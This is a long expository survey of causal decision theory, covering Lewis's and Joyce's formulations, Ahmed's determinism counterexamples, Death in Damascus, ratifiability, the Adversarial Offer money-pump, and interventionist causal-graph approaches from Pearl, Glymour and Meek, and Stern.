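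The formula needs a definite fact about what would result from each act. Gallow imagines a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Perhaps there is no fact about how the coin would land if the agent took the bet. Then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false, the agent gives each a credence of zero, and the bet has an expected utility of zero, the same as declining it.

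Lewis avoided this result by moving the chances inside the conditionals. For Lewis, a dependency hypothesis K specifies, for each available act, what the objective chances of the various outcomes would be if the agent performed it. The agent does not know which hypothesis is true, so

U(A) = sum over K of P(K) × Des(A and K),

where Des is desirability as Jeffrey defined it. In the coin case, the agent is certain of the hypothesis that heads would have a chance of one half, and the bet is worth 0.5 × (−$99) + 0.5 × (−$100) = −$99.50.

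Newcomb's problem has two acts and two possible states of the box, which allow four simple dependency hypotheses. The box would be full whatever the agent did, empty whatever the agent did, full only if the agent took one box, or full only if the agent took both. An agent who knows that the choice cannot affect the box gives the last two hypotheses a credence of zero. The first two have credences q and 1 − q, and the calculation is the same as Gibbard and Harper's. Someone who gave the third hypothesis a credence of 0.9 would be right to take one box, even by CDT, but under that hypothesis the box's contents depend causally on the choice.

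Lewis weights the hypotheses by P(K), the agent's credence in K without supposing any act. Replacing P(K) with P(K | A) gives Jeffrey's formula. Neal quotes Lewis's remark that it is "essential" to use the unconditional credences.

The two formulas agree when exactly one outcome would result from each act and the outcomes specify everything the agent cares about. Each hypothesis K is then a list of counterfactuals, one for each act. The credence P(A □→ O) is the total credence of the hypotheses that pair A with outcome O, so Gibbard and Harper's sum is Lewis's sum with the terms grouped by outcome. When the outcome is chancy and there is no fact about which one would result, as with the coin, only Lewis's formula gives the right answer.

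Brian Skyrms used Lewis's formula but took each K to be a full description of the causally relevant factors outside the agent's influence, which avoided relying on unanalysed counterfactuals. James Joyce, developing work by Howard Sobel, used imaging. Imaging on A redistributes the credence in each possible world over the worlds that might result there if the agent did A. This allows for cases where even the chances that would result are indeterminate. Kment points out in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that Lewis's and Joyce's theories agree with Gibbard and Harper's wherever exactly one outcome would result, so a counterexample to one theory in such a case is a counterexample to all three. The next section covers the interventionist version, which replaces closest worlds with interventions on a causal graph.

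### When the past and the laws fix the act

The closest worlds are supposed to share the actual past and obey the actual laws. If determinism is true, no world with a different act can do both. If an agent keeps her arm down, for example, yesterday's state of the universe and the laws together entail that she keeps it down, so a world in which she raises it must have a different past or break a law. Lewis accepted a broken law. In his closest worlds, history is the same until shortly before the act, when a "small miracle", a local breach of the actual laws, allows the arm to go up.

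Arif Ahmed devised bets that exploit this. In the first, as Kment presents it, P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together entail that the agent will not raise her arm. She is certain that determinism is true and that she cannot influence the past or the laws.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep arm down | $1 | −$10 |

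Since P is about yesterday, its truth does not depend counterfactually on what she does now. If p is her credence in P,

U(raise) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(keep down) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10.

Raising her arm comes out $9 better whatever p is. But given determinism, P is true exactly when she keeps her arm down, so she can neither win nor lose $10. She knows beforehand that she will lose $1 if she raises her arm and win $1 if she keeps it down. EDT recommends keeping it down, and Kment agrees with Ahmed that this is the only rational choice.

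In Ahmed's second case, an agent must affirm or deny L, a deterministic theory of the laws of nature, and she wants only to say something true. Suppose her credence in L is 0.9, and she thinks she is equally likely to affirm or deny L whether or not it is true. Suppose also that if L is false, past events already violate it.

| | Credence | Would affirming be true? | Would denying be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
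| L is true and she affirms it | 0.45 | yes | yes |
| L is true and she denies it | 0.45 | no | no |
| L is false | 0.10 | no | yes |

In the first row, denying L would have required a miracle, so L would have been false and the denial true. In the second row, affirming L would have required a miracle, so the affirmation would have been false. Affirming L therefore has an expected utility of 0.45 and denying it 0.55, even though she is 90% sure that L is true.

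The obvious response is to hold the laws fixed and let the past vary, as some philosophers have proposed. The closest worlds where the agent raises her arm then have a slightly different history all the way back, and this gives the right answer in both cases. But Kment shows that the first bet can be rewritten so that this response fails. Take the complete description of the universe that is in fact true of yesterday. The new proposition is that this description and the laws, whatever they are, together entail that she keeps her arm down. If supposing a different act doesn't change the laws, it doesn't change whether this proposition is true either. With the same payoffs, raising her arm is again $9 better.

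Kment also gives an example against a version of CDT that drops the counterfactuals and counts only the good that an act would cause. An agent and Mary each have a button, and the first press of either will improve the world tomorrow. The agent is certain that Mary will press hers later tonight, whatever the agent does. If the agent presses first, that press causes the improvement, but the improvement would have happened anyway. An agent who cares only that the world improves therefore has no reason to prefer pressing, and the counterfactual formula gets this right.

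Kment's own theory starts from the principle that when an agent supposes that she performs an act, she should remain certain of every fact that she is certain her decision does not affect. In the first bet, one such fact is that, given the laws, P is false if she raises her arm. If she remains certain of this while supposing that she raises her arm, she must also suppose that she loses $1. Kment adds that she should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with the unaffected facts. It follows that she should use EDT on the assumption that those facts determine her act, use CDT on the assumption that they do not, and average the two results according to her beliefs about which assumption is true.

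On this theory, even a small weight on EDT can be enough to favour one-boxing. Suppose the weight is the agent's credence d that the unaffected facts determine the choice, and the predictor is 90% accurate whichever choice the agent makes. EDT favours one-boxing by $799,000 and CDT favours two-boxing by $1,000. The theory then recommends one-boxing when 799,000 × d > 1,000 × (1 − d), or when d exceeds 0.00125 (one in 800). Kment accepts that the theory differs from orthodox CDT on some Newcomb problems, and restricts the dominance principle accordingly.

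Causal decision theorists have looked for less drastic repairs. Schwarz discusses one using Cian Dorr's case of Frank, who has spent his life defending a deterministic theory that is in fact true. Frank is fairly sure that he will not give $1,000 to charity. If he had given it, a small miracle would have falsified the theory and he would have wasted his life, so Gibbard and Harper's formula counts heavily against the gift. Sobel's version of the theory counts a result only if it would be a causal consequence of the act or is the case anyway. Giving to charity would not cause the theory to be false, so Frank can ignore the miracle. This is a natural causal treatment of Frank's case, but it is less clear that Sobel's version helps with the bet on the past, where raising the arm looked good because P, if true, is true anyway.

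Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson have proposed "Selective Causal Decision Theory", which treats some counterfactuals as irrelevant to deliberation. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon credits it with handling Ahmed's cases while letting agents deliberate about predetermined choices. But Solomon doubts whether it still recommends taking both boxes in every Newcomb problem, which was the original reason for causal decision theory.

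### Death in Damascus

The other main difficulty is independent of determinism. Gibbard and Harper describe a man who meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo, where Death is waiting and had an appointment with him all along. Death makes these appointments weeks ahead, using very good predictions of where people will be.

Under Khan's payoffs, staying yields 10 or 0 and fleeing yields 9 or −1, with the higher figure if Death is in the city the traveller does not choose. Let p be the traveller's credence that Death is in Aleppo. Then U(stay) = 10p and U(flee) = 9(1 − p) − p = 9 − 10p, so fleeing looks better when p is below 0.45 and staying when p is above it.

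But p depends on what she thinks she will do. If Death's predictions are right 99% of the time whichever city she chooses, and f is her credence that she will flee, then p = 0.99f + 0.01(1 − f) = 0.01 + 0.98f.

| Credence in fleeing, f | Credence that Death is in Aleppo, p | U(stay) | U(flee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.206 | 2.06 | 6.94 |
| 0.449 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.696 | 6.96 | 2.04 |
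| 1 | 0.99 | 9.9 | −0.9 |

Whichever option she leans towards, the other looks better. In Newcomb's problem, a change in the agent's leaning never changes the ranking, because two-boxing dominates. EDT avoids this instability in the Death case. It assigns 0.1 to staying and −0.9 to fleeing, so according to EDT she should stay.

### Which credences should the agent use?

CDT's formulas do not specify when the agent's credences should be taken. She could use those she had before deliberating. *Death in Damascus*, a page on the Alignment Forum, describes an agent who at first thinks there is only a 0.01% chance that she will travel to Aleppo. When she hears Death's announcement, she concludes that Damascus is almost certainly the fatal city and flees to Aleppo, expecting a 99.99% chance of survival. Against a perfect predictor the true chance is zero, so a bookmaker can profit by selling her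 a $1 ticket that pays $11 if she survives.

Alternatively, she could use the credences she would have on learning which act she had chosen. Andy Egan argued for something like this with the case of Mary, who is deciding whether to shoot her rival. A brain lesion makes people likely to shoot and also makes them miss. In Joyce's version of the case, a hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0. One person in five has the lesion. 80% of people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss. 10% of people without it shoot, and they always hit. At first Mary's credence that she has the lesion is 0.2, so U(shoot) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2, and by CDT she should shoot. But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion. If she uses the credence she would have on learning that she shoots, U(shoot) falls to (1/3) × 10 + (2/3) × (−30), or about −16.7.

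The trouble is that this method turns CDT into EDT. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, traces the proof to Gibbard and Harper's own paper. In any world where the agent does A, the counterfactual A □→ S is true exactly when S is true. Therefore

P(A □→ S | A) = P((A □→ S) and A) / P(A) = P(S and A) / P(A) = P(S | A).

Fusco shows that the same collapse occurs when the counterfactuals are about chances, as Lewis's are. So Egan's method recommends one box in Newcomb's problem, although it was meant to protect Mary while still recommending two boxes.

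Causal decision theorists adopted Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability, which uses the later credences only as a test. The agent supposes that she has settled on an act and updates her beliefs about the prediction accordingly. The act is ratifiable if, given those beliefs, it is still at least as good as any other by CDT. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is ratifiable and one-boxing is not. In Death in Damascus, neither act is ratifiable.

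The test can also favour an act that pays less. In an example from Schwarz's textbook, an agent may take one of three boxes: red, green or transparent. The columns show which box a demon predicted the agent would take.

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

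If the demon never makes a mistake, an agent who settles on red should think green would be better, and vice versa. Only the transparent box is ratifiable, since all three acts are worth £100 to an agent who settles on it, but agents who take the red box get £120.

A different repair is to deliberate to equilibrium. Skyrms proposed that an agent let each calculation change her credences about her own act, then recalculate until nothing changes. Joyce argues that CDT requires this, because an agent should use all freely available evidence about what her acts would cause before she acts, and the result of her last calculation is such evidence. The traveller ends at the middle row of the table, with a credence of about 0.449 in fleeing. Mary ends with a credence of 0.25 in the lesion, which makes shooting worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−30) = 0, the same as not shooting.

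At equilibrium the acts are tied, so Joyce concludes that the agent may simply pick one, and that Mary may rationally shoot. Many people find that hard to accept, though Joyce puts little weight on such intuitions. Frank Arntzenius has tentatively suggested that decision theory should assess only the agent's credences at the end of deliberation, but the agent still has to choose where to go the next morning. There can also be more than one equilibrium. With the three boxes, a credence of 2/3 in taking red and 1/3 in taking green is an equilibrium at which those two acts are worth £110 each, but certainty of taking the transparent box is also an equilibrium, so where deliberation ends can depend on where it starts.

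The traveller can also expect to do much worse than the tie suggests. She values each act at 4.5, but once she knows which she has chosen, she will value it at 0.1 or −0.9. Suppose she can toss a fair coin whose result Death cannot predict. Tossing it is worth the average of 10p and 9 − 10p, which is 4.5 wherever Death is. According to EDT, she should pay up to 4.4 for the coin. According to CDT, at equilibrium she should pay nothing, since both acts already look as good as the toss. Ahmed calls CDT's advice absurd. Joyce replies that one of the two cities is safe and that, given what the traveller knows when she chooses, each is as likely to be safe as the coin is to save her. That is a fair account of CDT's reasoning, but about half of the people who buy the coin survive, compared with almost none of those who follow CDT's advice.

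### Taking money from a causal decision theorist

Causal decision theorists can dismiss their poor returns in Newcomb's problem by saying that the predictor gave them worse options. This reply is less convincing when the agent could have declined to take part without loss. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes such a case, called the Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a risk-neutral buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

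If he buys a box, it contains the $3 only if she predicted his choice wrongly, so his expected payoff is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. He should therefore buy nothing, according to EDT.

To apply CDT, let p1 and p2 be the buyer's credences that the predictor predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, respectively, and p0 his credence that she predicted he would buy neither. Box 1 contains money with probability p0 + p2, and box 2 with probability p0 + p1. Because the credences sum to 1, these two probabilities sum to 1 + p0, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The causal expected utility of buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so under CDT he should buy a box. Once he has bought it, he too expects to have lost money.

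Oesterheld and Conitzer then make the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He cannot bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes. He knows that he follows CDT and will buy one, and he treats that purchase like any other future event, one with an expected loss of $0.25. So he pays $0.20 to avoid it, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. A buyer who followed EDT on Monday and expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would pay too.

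CDT is also known to be inconsistent over time in Newcomb's problem. CDT recommends paying to commit to one-boxing before the predictor examines the agent, but taking both boxes afterwards. The recommendation changes because the examination ends the agent's influence over the box. In the Adversarial Offer, however, the prediction comes before both decisions, and nothing relevant happens between them.

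The seller can profit even if she predicts the buyer only slightly better than chance. Random guessing between the two boxes is right half the time, and a seller who is right with probability 1/2 + ε can profit by lowering the prize from $3 to anything between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). A causal decision theorist who objects that nobody can predict the buyer well enough must therefore claim that he is completely unpredictable. A deterministic computer program is not unpredictable to a seller who has its source code. Tossing a coin would protect the buyer if the seller could not predict it, but she can respond by emptying both boxes whenever she sees him toss one.

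Ratifiability does not help, because buying box 1, buying box 2 and buying nothing all fail the test. Buying nothing fails because someone sure of doing so should expect both boxes to be full. Oesterheld and Conitzer are more hopeful about a version of CDT that judges each act by the worst probability distribution for that act, out of a given set. This version declines to buy a box in the Adversarial Offer and still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In *Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated*, Solomon uses risk aversion to defend CDT in several unstable problems, including one with a safe third option, but the Adversarial Offer stipulates a risk-neutral buyer.

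Schwarz replies in *More troublesome sequential choices* that Oesterheld and Conitzer let the buyer act on the credences he had before deliberating. On Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, an act must have the highest expected utility at the time of choice. A buyer who settles on box 1 expects it to be empty and prefers box 2, so he cannot rationally settle on either box, or on buying nothing. He should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how his indecision will end, the box he takes is full half the time. He makes an average profit of $0.50, has no reason to pay on Monday, and does better than a follower of EDT, who earns nothing.

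If the seller can foresee it with probability 0.75, the buyer again loses $0.25 on average, and Schwarz accepts that neither a choice nor a state of indecision is then stable. He thinks that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, but could also understand someone who said that the norms of rationality don't settle what to do here. A buyer who expects to do something foolish on Tuesday might then reasonably pay the $0.20. On this account, CDT doesn't recommend buying a box, but it makes no recommendation at all to a buyer whom someone can predict.

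Schwarz finds another case, due to Gallow, more troubling because CDT does give a stable recommendation in it. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box the agent will end up with, $100 in the next box and −$100 in the one before. Suppose the agent has taken A. If it expects to keep A, it should expect A to be empty and B to hold $100, so swapping would leave it $40 better off. If it expects to swap, it should expect A to hold −$100 and B to be empty, so swapping would still leave it $40 better off. CDT therefore recommends swapping whichever box the agent took, and an agent that swaps will almost certainly end up $60 poorer. An agent that follows EDT keeps its first box and breaks even.

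Schwarz compares the case to Newcomb's problem, since the predictor tends to put −$100 in the first box if the agent follows CDT and nothing if the agent follows EDT. Agents who keep their first box almost always break even. The agent who pays knows this but expects its own first box to hold −$100. Remaining undecided doesn't help here either, because swapping is the better act at every stage of deliberation.

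## Causal dependence through interventions on a graph

The counterfactual formulas depend on a judgement about which facts would stay the same if the agent acted differently. Interventionists use a causal graph to make that judgement. They suppose that something outside the graph sets the act, remove the arrows into the act, and calculate the effects along the remaining arrows. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) traces this version of CDT to Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, and names Judea Pearl, Christopher Hitchcock and Reuben Stern among those who developed it.

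### What a graph implies about probabilities

The Causal Markov Condition is the main link between a causal graph and its probabilities. Under this condition, each variable is independent of every variable it does not influence, given the values of its direct causes. The condition applies only to graphs that include every common cause of their variables.

In a simple graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition causes both the prediction and the choice, and these two together cause the payoff. For disposition c, prediction p and choice a, the condition gives

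P(c, p, a) = P(c) × P(p | c) × P(a | c).

A test known as d-separation shows which independences follow from the condition. Take any path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head is a collider. The path is closed if

- it contains a variable that is not a collider and that we have conditioned on, or
- it contains a collider, and we have conditioned neither on that collider nor on anything it influences.

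If every path between two variables is closed, they are independent given the variables we have conditioned on. If any path is open, they may be correlated, but they don't have to be.

The less obvious rule is that conditioning on a collider, or common effect, opens the path between its causes. Stern illustrates this in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* with Fiona, who eats lunch and dinner at restaurants with separate suppliers. Contamination at one restaurant is no evidence about the other. But if she has food poisoning the next day and learns that the lunch was safe, she should become more confident that the dinner was contaminated.

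We can represent an intervention by adding a variable I to the Newcomb graph, with a single arrow into the choice. The two paths from I to the prediction are I → choice ← disposition → prediction and I → choice → payoff ← prediction. Each contains a collider, so both are closed until the agent learns its choice or payoff. The intervention is therefore no evidence about the disposition or the prediction, although the choice itself is.

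### Glymour and Meek's proposal

Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the dispute between EDT and CDT is misplaced. On their proposal, both sides can choose the act with the highest conditional expected utility, but they differ about what to condition on because only followers of CDT regard a choice as an intervention.

Suppose that the two dispositions are equally likely, that the prediction matches the disposition with probability 0.9, and that the choice follows the disposition unless something intervenes. If an agent conditions on taking one box, it becomes certain that it has the one-boxing disposition. If it instead conditions on an intervention to take one box, it learns nothing about its disposition, so the probability of the million is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

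| | Conditioning on the act | Conditioning on an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| P(million), one box | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| P(million), both boxes | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With the usual prizes, the first column gives the EDT values calculated earlier, which favour taking one box, and the second gives the CDT values, which favour taking both.

Pearl reaches the same figures without adding a variable to the graph. In place of P(y | a), Pearl's rule uses P(y | do(a)), which one obtains by deleting the factor P(a | c) from the product above and setting the choice to a. For the prediction, the two quantities are

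P(p | a) = sum over c of P(c | a) × P(p | c)

P(p | do(a)) = sum over c of P(c) × P(p | c).

Conditioning on an act and intervening on it differ only in whether the act changes the probability of the agent's disposition. Followers of EDT can often get the same result as intervening by conditioning on whatever confounds the correlation, and Vassend regards the tickle defence as an example of this.

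The two methods give the same numbers but interpret the intervention differently. Glymour and Meek treat it as an event, which the agent can condition on like any other, whereas Pearl's do(a) is an instruction to alter the distribution. Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices* that Glymour and Meek make this difference hard to maintain, because they treat "no intervention" as the actual value of I and the other values as hypothetical. If the hypothetical values have probability zero, conditioning on them is no longer the ordinary operation that EDT uses. Huber argues in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* that in graphs without loops the probabilities after an intervention are imaging probabilities, the kind that Joyce's version of CDT uses, and that these are in turn a kind of conditional probability.

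### An agent unsure whether it is intervening

Pearl thinks agents should always represent their choices as interventions. Stern (2016) disagrees in the dissertation *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*. If a predictor is right in every possible case, no outside cause can change the choice without changing the prediction. An agent that knows this should be certain that it is not intervening, and Stern thinks it should take one box. It still has a decision to make, because it does not yet know what it will do.

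In other cases the agent can't tell whether their choice is an intervention. Stern imagines 100 people facing Newcomb's problem, ten of whom have temporarily received free will that no prior cause determines. None of them knows who the ten are. The predictor is right about the other 90 and, by luck, about five of the ten. Each person should have a credence of 0.1 that their choice is an intervention.

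A natural approach is to average the two calculations, weighting Pearl's formula by the credence w that one is intervening and Jeffrey's by 1 − w. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, taking one box is worth $950,000 − $51,000 = $899,000 more than taking both under Jeffrey's formula, and $1,000 less under Pearl's. Taking both boxes therefore has the higher average only if 1,000 × w > 899,000 × (1 − w), or w > 899/900, so a slight doubt that one is intervening is enough to favour one box, as in Kment's theory.

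Stern rejects this average because of a case in which Moriah is considering making her skin yellow for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes yellow skin and fatigue. An obsession with Halloween also causes yellow skin, and makes other children avoid the obsessed person. Moriah suspects that her intention comes from such an obsession, so she isn't certain that she is intervening. But she knows that iron deficiency doesn't influence her intention. The average still gives some weight to conditioning on yellow skin, which raises the probability of fatigue and counts against the costume.

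Stern proposes conditioning on the intention instead of the act, and including in the graph whatever might influence the intention. The path intention → yellow skin ← iron deficiency → fatigue is closed, so fatigue does not affect the decision. The path through the obsession stays open, so Moriah should still worry about being avoided. This seems right for Moriah, but the rule also gives someone in the smoking lesion problem a reason not to smoke if the lesion might be influencing her intention. Stern accepts this result, but most followers of CDT would not.

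### An agent unsure of the chances

Even an agent certain that it is intervening can go wrong by using Glymour and Meek's formula. The Causal Markov Condition constrains objective chances, and an agent that does not know the chances may reasonably have credences that violate it. Stern raised this problem, and Schwarz works through an example with the structure of the smoking lesion problem in the blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* (2017). The agent gives a credence of 0.5 to each of two hypotheses. On one, cancer and an intervention to smoke each have a chance of 0.9, independently of each other. On the other, each has a chance of 0.1.

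The agent's credence in cancer is 0.5. Conditional on an intervention to smoke, its credence in the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, and its credence in cancer rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, just as a first head raised the probability of a second with the coin of unknown bias. The agent would abstain from smoking because of a correlation it knows is not causal.

Stern's "interventionist decision theory" avoids this by returning to Lewis's formula, with causal models in the role of the dependency hypotheses K:

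U(a) = sum over K of P(K) × [sum over y of P(y | do(a), K) × u(y)].

The weights P(K) do not change with the act, so both acts leave the probability of cancer at 0.5. But the agent no longer maximises conditional expected utility, and keeping that rule was the point of Glymour and Meek's proposal.

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to keep their formula. The problem is that the two hypotheses assign different chances to the intervention, so intervening is evidence for one of them. Under Stern's principle of Chance Indifference, a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance. All hypotheses compatible with a genuine choice then assign the same chance to intervening, and the independence carries over to the agent's credences. A weaker principle, Chance Transparency, also suffices. It requires only that the agent be certain of the chance of each option.

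### Muggsy's choice

The rule about colliders also produces a new kind of Newcomb problem, in which the act and the outcome have no common cause. In Stern's example, two independent genetic conditions cause shortness. One also disposes people to smoke, and the other disposes them to lung cancer. Muggsy knows he is short. He would find smoking unpleasant and would hate to get cancer.

Suppose that each condition affects 100 people in a population of 1,000, with ten people having both, and that people are short exactly when they have at least one. Suppose that 80% of people with the smoking condition smoke, as do 20% of those without it. Of the 190 short people, 98 smoke and 92 do not. The cancer condition affects 26 of these smokers (27%) and 74 of the abstainers (80%). Smoking would be good news for Muggsy, since it suggests that the smoking condition made him short. If he dislikes cancer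 enough, EDT recommends smoking.

An intervention to smoke provides no such evidence. The path from it to cancer runs through smoking, the smoking condition, shortness and the cancer condition. Muggsy's knowledge of his height opens the path at shortness, but the path is still closed at smoking, which is also a collider. The probability of the cancer condition is 100/190, or 53%, whichever act he considers, so he should not smoke.

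### Evidence about the outcome

Muggsy's evidence concerns something his act does not influence. In what Stern calls "exotic choice", the agent already has evidence about an outcome of the choice, perhaps from an oracle. *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (Hitchcock 2015) extended Glymour and Meek's analysis to cases involving crystal balls and time travellers. In Hitchcock's method, the agent first supposes an intervention on the act, then conditions on the evidence in the resulting distribution.

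Suppose that smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and that an oracle tells someone who would enjoy smoking that her lungs will blacken. Conditioning on the state of her lungs blocks the path intervention → smoking → black lungs → cancer, so she may as well smoke. This reasoning requires her to model the intervention before she conditions. If she conditioned first, in the distribution without an intervention, she would learn only that her lungs would blacken if she didn't intervene, and abstaining might still seem to prevent this.

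The method also handles Andy Egan's case of an agent whose time machine can reach the Library of Alexandria just before it burned. She can send fire engines to save the whole library, or go back herself and steal one volume. Suppose that, before the historical record is taken into account, the fire engines have a 0.5 chance of saving every volume and otherwise save none, and the theft has a 0.3 chance of success. According to the record, not every volume survived. Conditioning on this after each intervention reduces the fire engines' chance of saving anything to zero and leaves the theft's chance at 0.3. She should therefore steal the volume, as Egan also concluded.

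Hitchcock's method gives a less causal answer when the evidence concerns a collider. In an example that Stern credits to Nevin Climenhaga, a burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random tonight, break down the door if it is still standing, and take everything. A crystal ball shows the owner of one house that her door will be down tomorrow morning. She could kick it down herself now, which would hurt her foot a little. If only she or the burglar could break the door, then given what the ball shows, the probability that her house is burgled is 1 if she does not kick and 1/1,000 if she does. Hitchcock's method therefore recommends kicking, although the kick does not affect which house the burglar picks.

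Stern proposes that in such cases the agent should update by conditioning on an intervention that brings the evidence about, instead of on the evidence itself. The owner supposes that something outside the graph makes the door fall, independently of both her and the burglar. The probability of a burglary is then 1/1,000 whatever she does, so she has no reason to kick.

This is odd to suppose, since the broken door should make her fear a burglary. Stern grants that the update does not describe what she should believe, but defends it as part of what choosing is. On this view, which Stern takes from Frank Ramsey, people deliberating must treat their choice as independent of anything they regard as settled. Usually only facts about the past are settled, and treating the choice as an intervention makes it independent of them. Exotic evidence also settles part of the future, so the agent must set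 aside the possibility that her own act explains the evidence. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern derives this requirement from Chance Indifference, because evidence about an effect of the choice would make some options more likely than others.

The rule is also useful in cases without oracles. Suppose a gene blackens the lungs and also protects against cancer, and a test shows that a patient's lungs are already black. The best available statistical model may include only the later state of the lungs. If she conditions on that variable, abstaining from smoking looks like evidence that she has the protective gene. It is better to suppose an intervention on the variable, because her lungs will be black for reasons independent of her present choice.

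But the intervention can also remove information that a causal decision theorist would want to use. Suppose a pill and an allergy can each cause a rash, and the pill is dangerous to people with the allergy. An oracle's report that the patient will have a rash is some evidence of the allergy, and so a reason to refuse the pill. Intervening on the rash cuts its link to the allergy, so the report no longer gives a reason to refuse. Stern acknowledges this kind of difficulty and leaves it for later work. The rule also doesn't give a unique answer when the evidence only excludes some outcomes, as in Alexandria, since different partial interventions would exclude the same outcomes.

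Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that foreknowledge creates no new problems for CDT, and that Hitchcock's and Stern's theories depart from orthodox CDT only when the agent has foreknowledge. In one of Gallow's examples, Santa has wrapped a toy for one child and coal for another, and an oracle says that the first child will put a sticker on the gift that contains the toy. Conditioning on this report after an intervention makes it certain that the child gets the toy if she puts the sticker on her own gift. On Gallow's version of CDT, the sticker accomplishes nothing because it does not change what Santa wrapped.

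### Schwarz's objection

All of these proposals need choices that can count as interventions. In his post, Schwarz doubts that they always can. The agent's disposition may fully determine the choice, and the predictor may make mistakes only because it has an imperfect view of that disposition. Then no outside cause of the choice can serve as an intervention, yet the agent still has a decision to make, as a robot would. Even when there are outside causes, they may have nothing to do with the agent's reasons. Random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles would technically qualify as interventions, but what they are evidence for doesn't show what the agent should do.

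Schwarz therefore suggested dropping the interventions and keeping Lewis's formula, with causal models as the hypotheses. The chance of the million is 1 in one model and 0 in the other. Two-boxing is $1,000 better in each model, even if the agent conditions on the ordinary act.

Schwarz withdrew this suggestion in a second post, *IDT again*, after a conversation with Stern. The suggestion conflicts with the Minimality Condition, under which a graph may not contain an arrow that can be deleted without violating the Causal Markov Condition. In the model where the million is certainly there, its probability is plausibly 1 given either prediction. Deleting the arrow from the prediction to the box would then not violate the Markov Condition, so Minimality rules out the graph that contains it. But the arrow belongs in the graph, because the prediction did cause the box's contents.

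One could insist that the contents still depend on the prediction in this model, even though the contents have probability 1. Schwarz replies that the choice could then again be evidence about the contents, through the prediction. To prevent this, the conditional probabilities would have to be asymmetric. In the model where the box is empty, a one-box prediction would make one-boxing probable, but one-boxing would leave a one-box prediction improbable. Schwarz does not find this unreasonable, but thinks it amounts to building causal relations into the conditional probabilities, which orthodox causal models do not do.

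The alternative is a single model in which the opaque box's contents are still uncertain. This model supports two-boxing only if it treats the decision as an outside cause, independent of the prediction. But the agent should be confident that the predictor has foreseen its decision, whatever that is. As in Wolpert and Benford's argument, the decision cannot be independent of the prediction if the predictor is right with probability 0.9 whichever act the agent chooses. Schwarz concludes that every version of the interventionist theory seems to recommend acting on merely evidential correlations in some circumstances.

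### Which premise to give up

The Minimality Condition is fairly easy to relax here. It keeps superfluous arrows out of a graph, which matters most when someone is inferring the graph from data, but in Newcomb's problem the arrows come from the story. An equation can also specify how the contents would vary with the prediction even when the prediction is certain. But if the agent keeps two models and gives up Minimality, the theory is Lewis's again. Two-boxing then follows from the decision to count the contents as settled within each hypothesis, and the graph adds little. Stern mentions another option, reading the probabilities as chances at a time before any of the variables had taken its value. This satisfies Minimality, but it makes the contents uncertain again and so brings back the difficulty with a single model.

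Stern's own answer is to drop the assumption that the agent must believe it is intervening. In Newcomb's problem, the agent should be confident that it is not intervening, but because the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, it should consider only the possibilities in which it does intervene. This answer has a serious problem when the agent can be certain that it isn't intervening, as with a perfect predictor. Stern says that in some exotic cases it does not matter what an agent does if it is certain that its choice is not genuine, and the same reasoning would apply here. Yet a million dollars still depends on what sort of agent it is, and Stern's dissertation argued persuasively that such an agent has a decision to make. The dissertation's rule gives the agent sensible advice, but that advice is to take one box, which a causal decision theorist cannot accept.

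The easiest premise to give up is probably Glymour and Meek's claim that an intervention is an event on which the agent conditions. If do(a) is only a way of supposing an act, it needs no outside cause, and the predictor's accuracy is no objection to it. A single model then gives the million a probability of 0.5 for either act, and CDT recommends both boxes. Lewis's weights can handle uncertainty about the chances. But the two camps are again using different rules. An agent that has decided on one box gives the million a probability of 0.9, and interventionists must explain why it should have used 0.5 when deciding.

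## Putting the decision rule into the causal graph

Pearl's do(a) gives the million the same probability for both acts because it cuts the act off from the disposition the predictor examined. An agent could instead suppose an intervention on the disposition. If the predictor reads dispositions correctly 90% of the time, the probability of the million is 0.9 when the disposition is set to one-boxing and 0.1 when it is set to two-boxing. The expected payoffs are $900,000 and $101,000, the same as under EDT, although this calculation follows only causal arrows.

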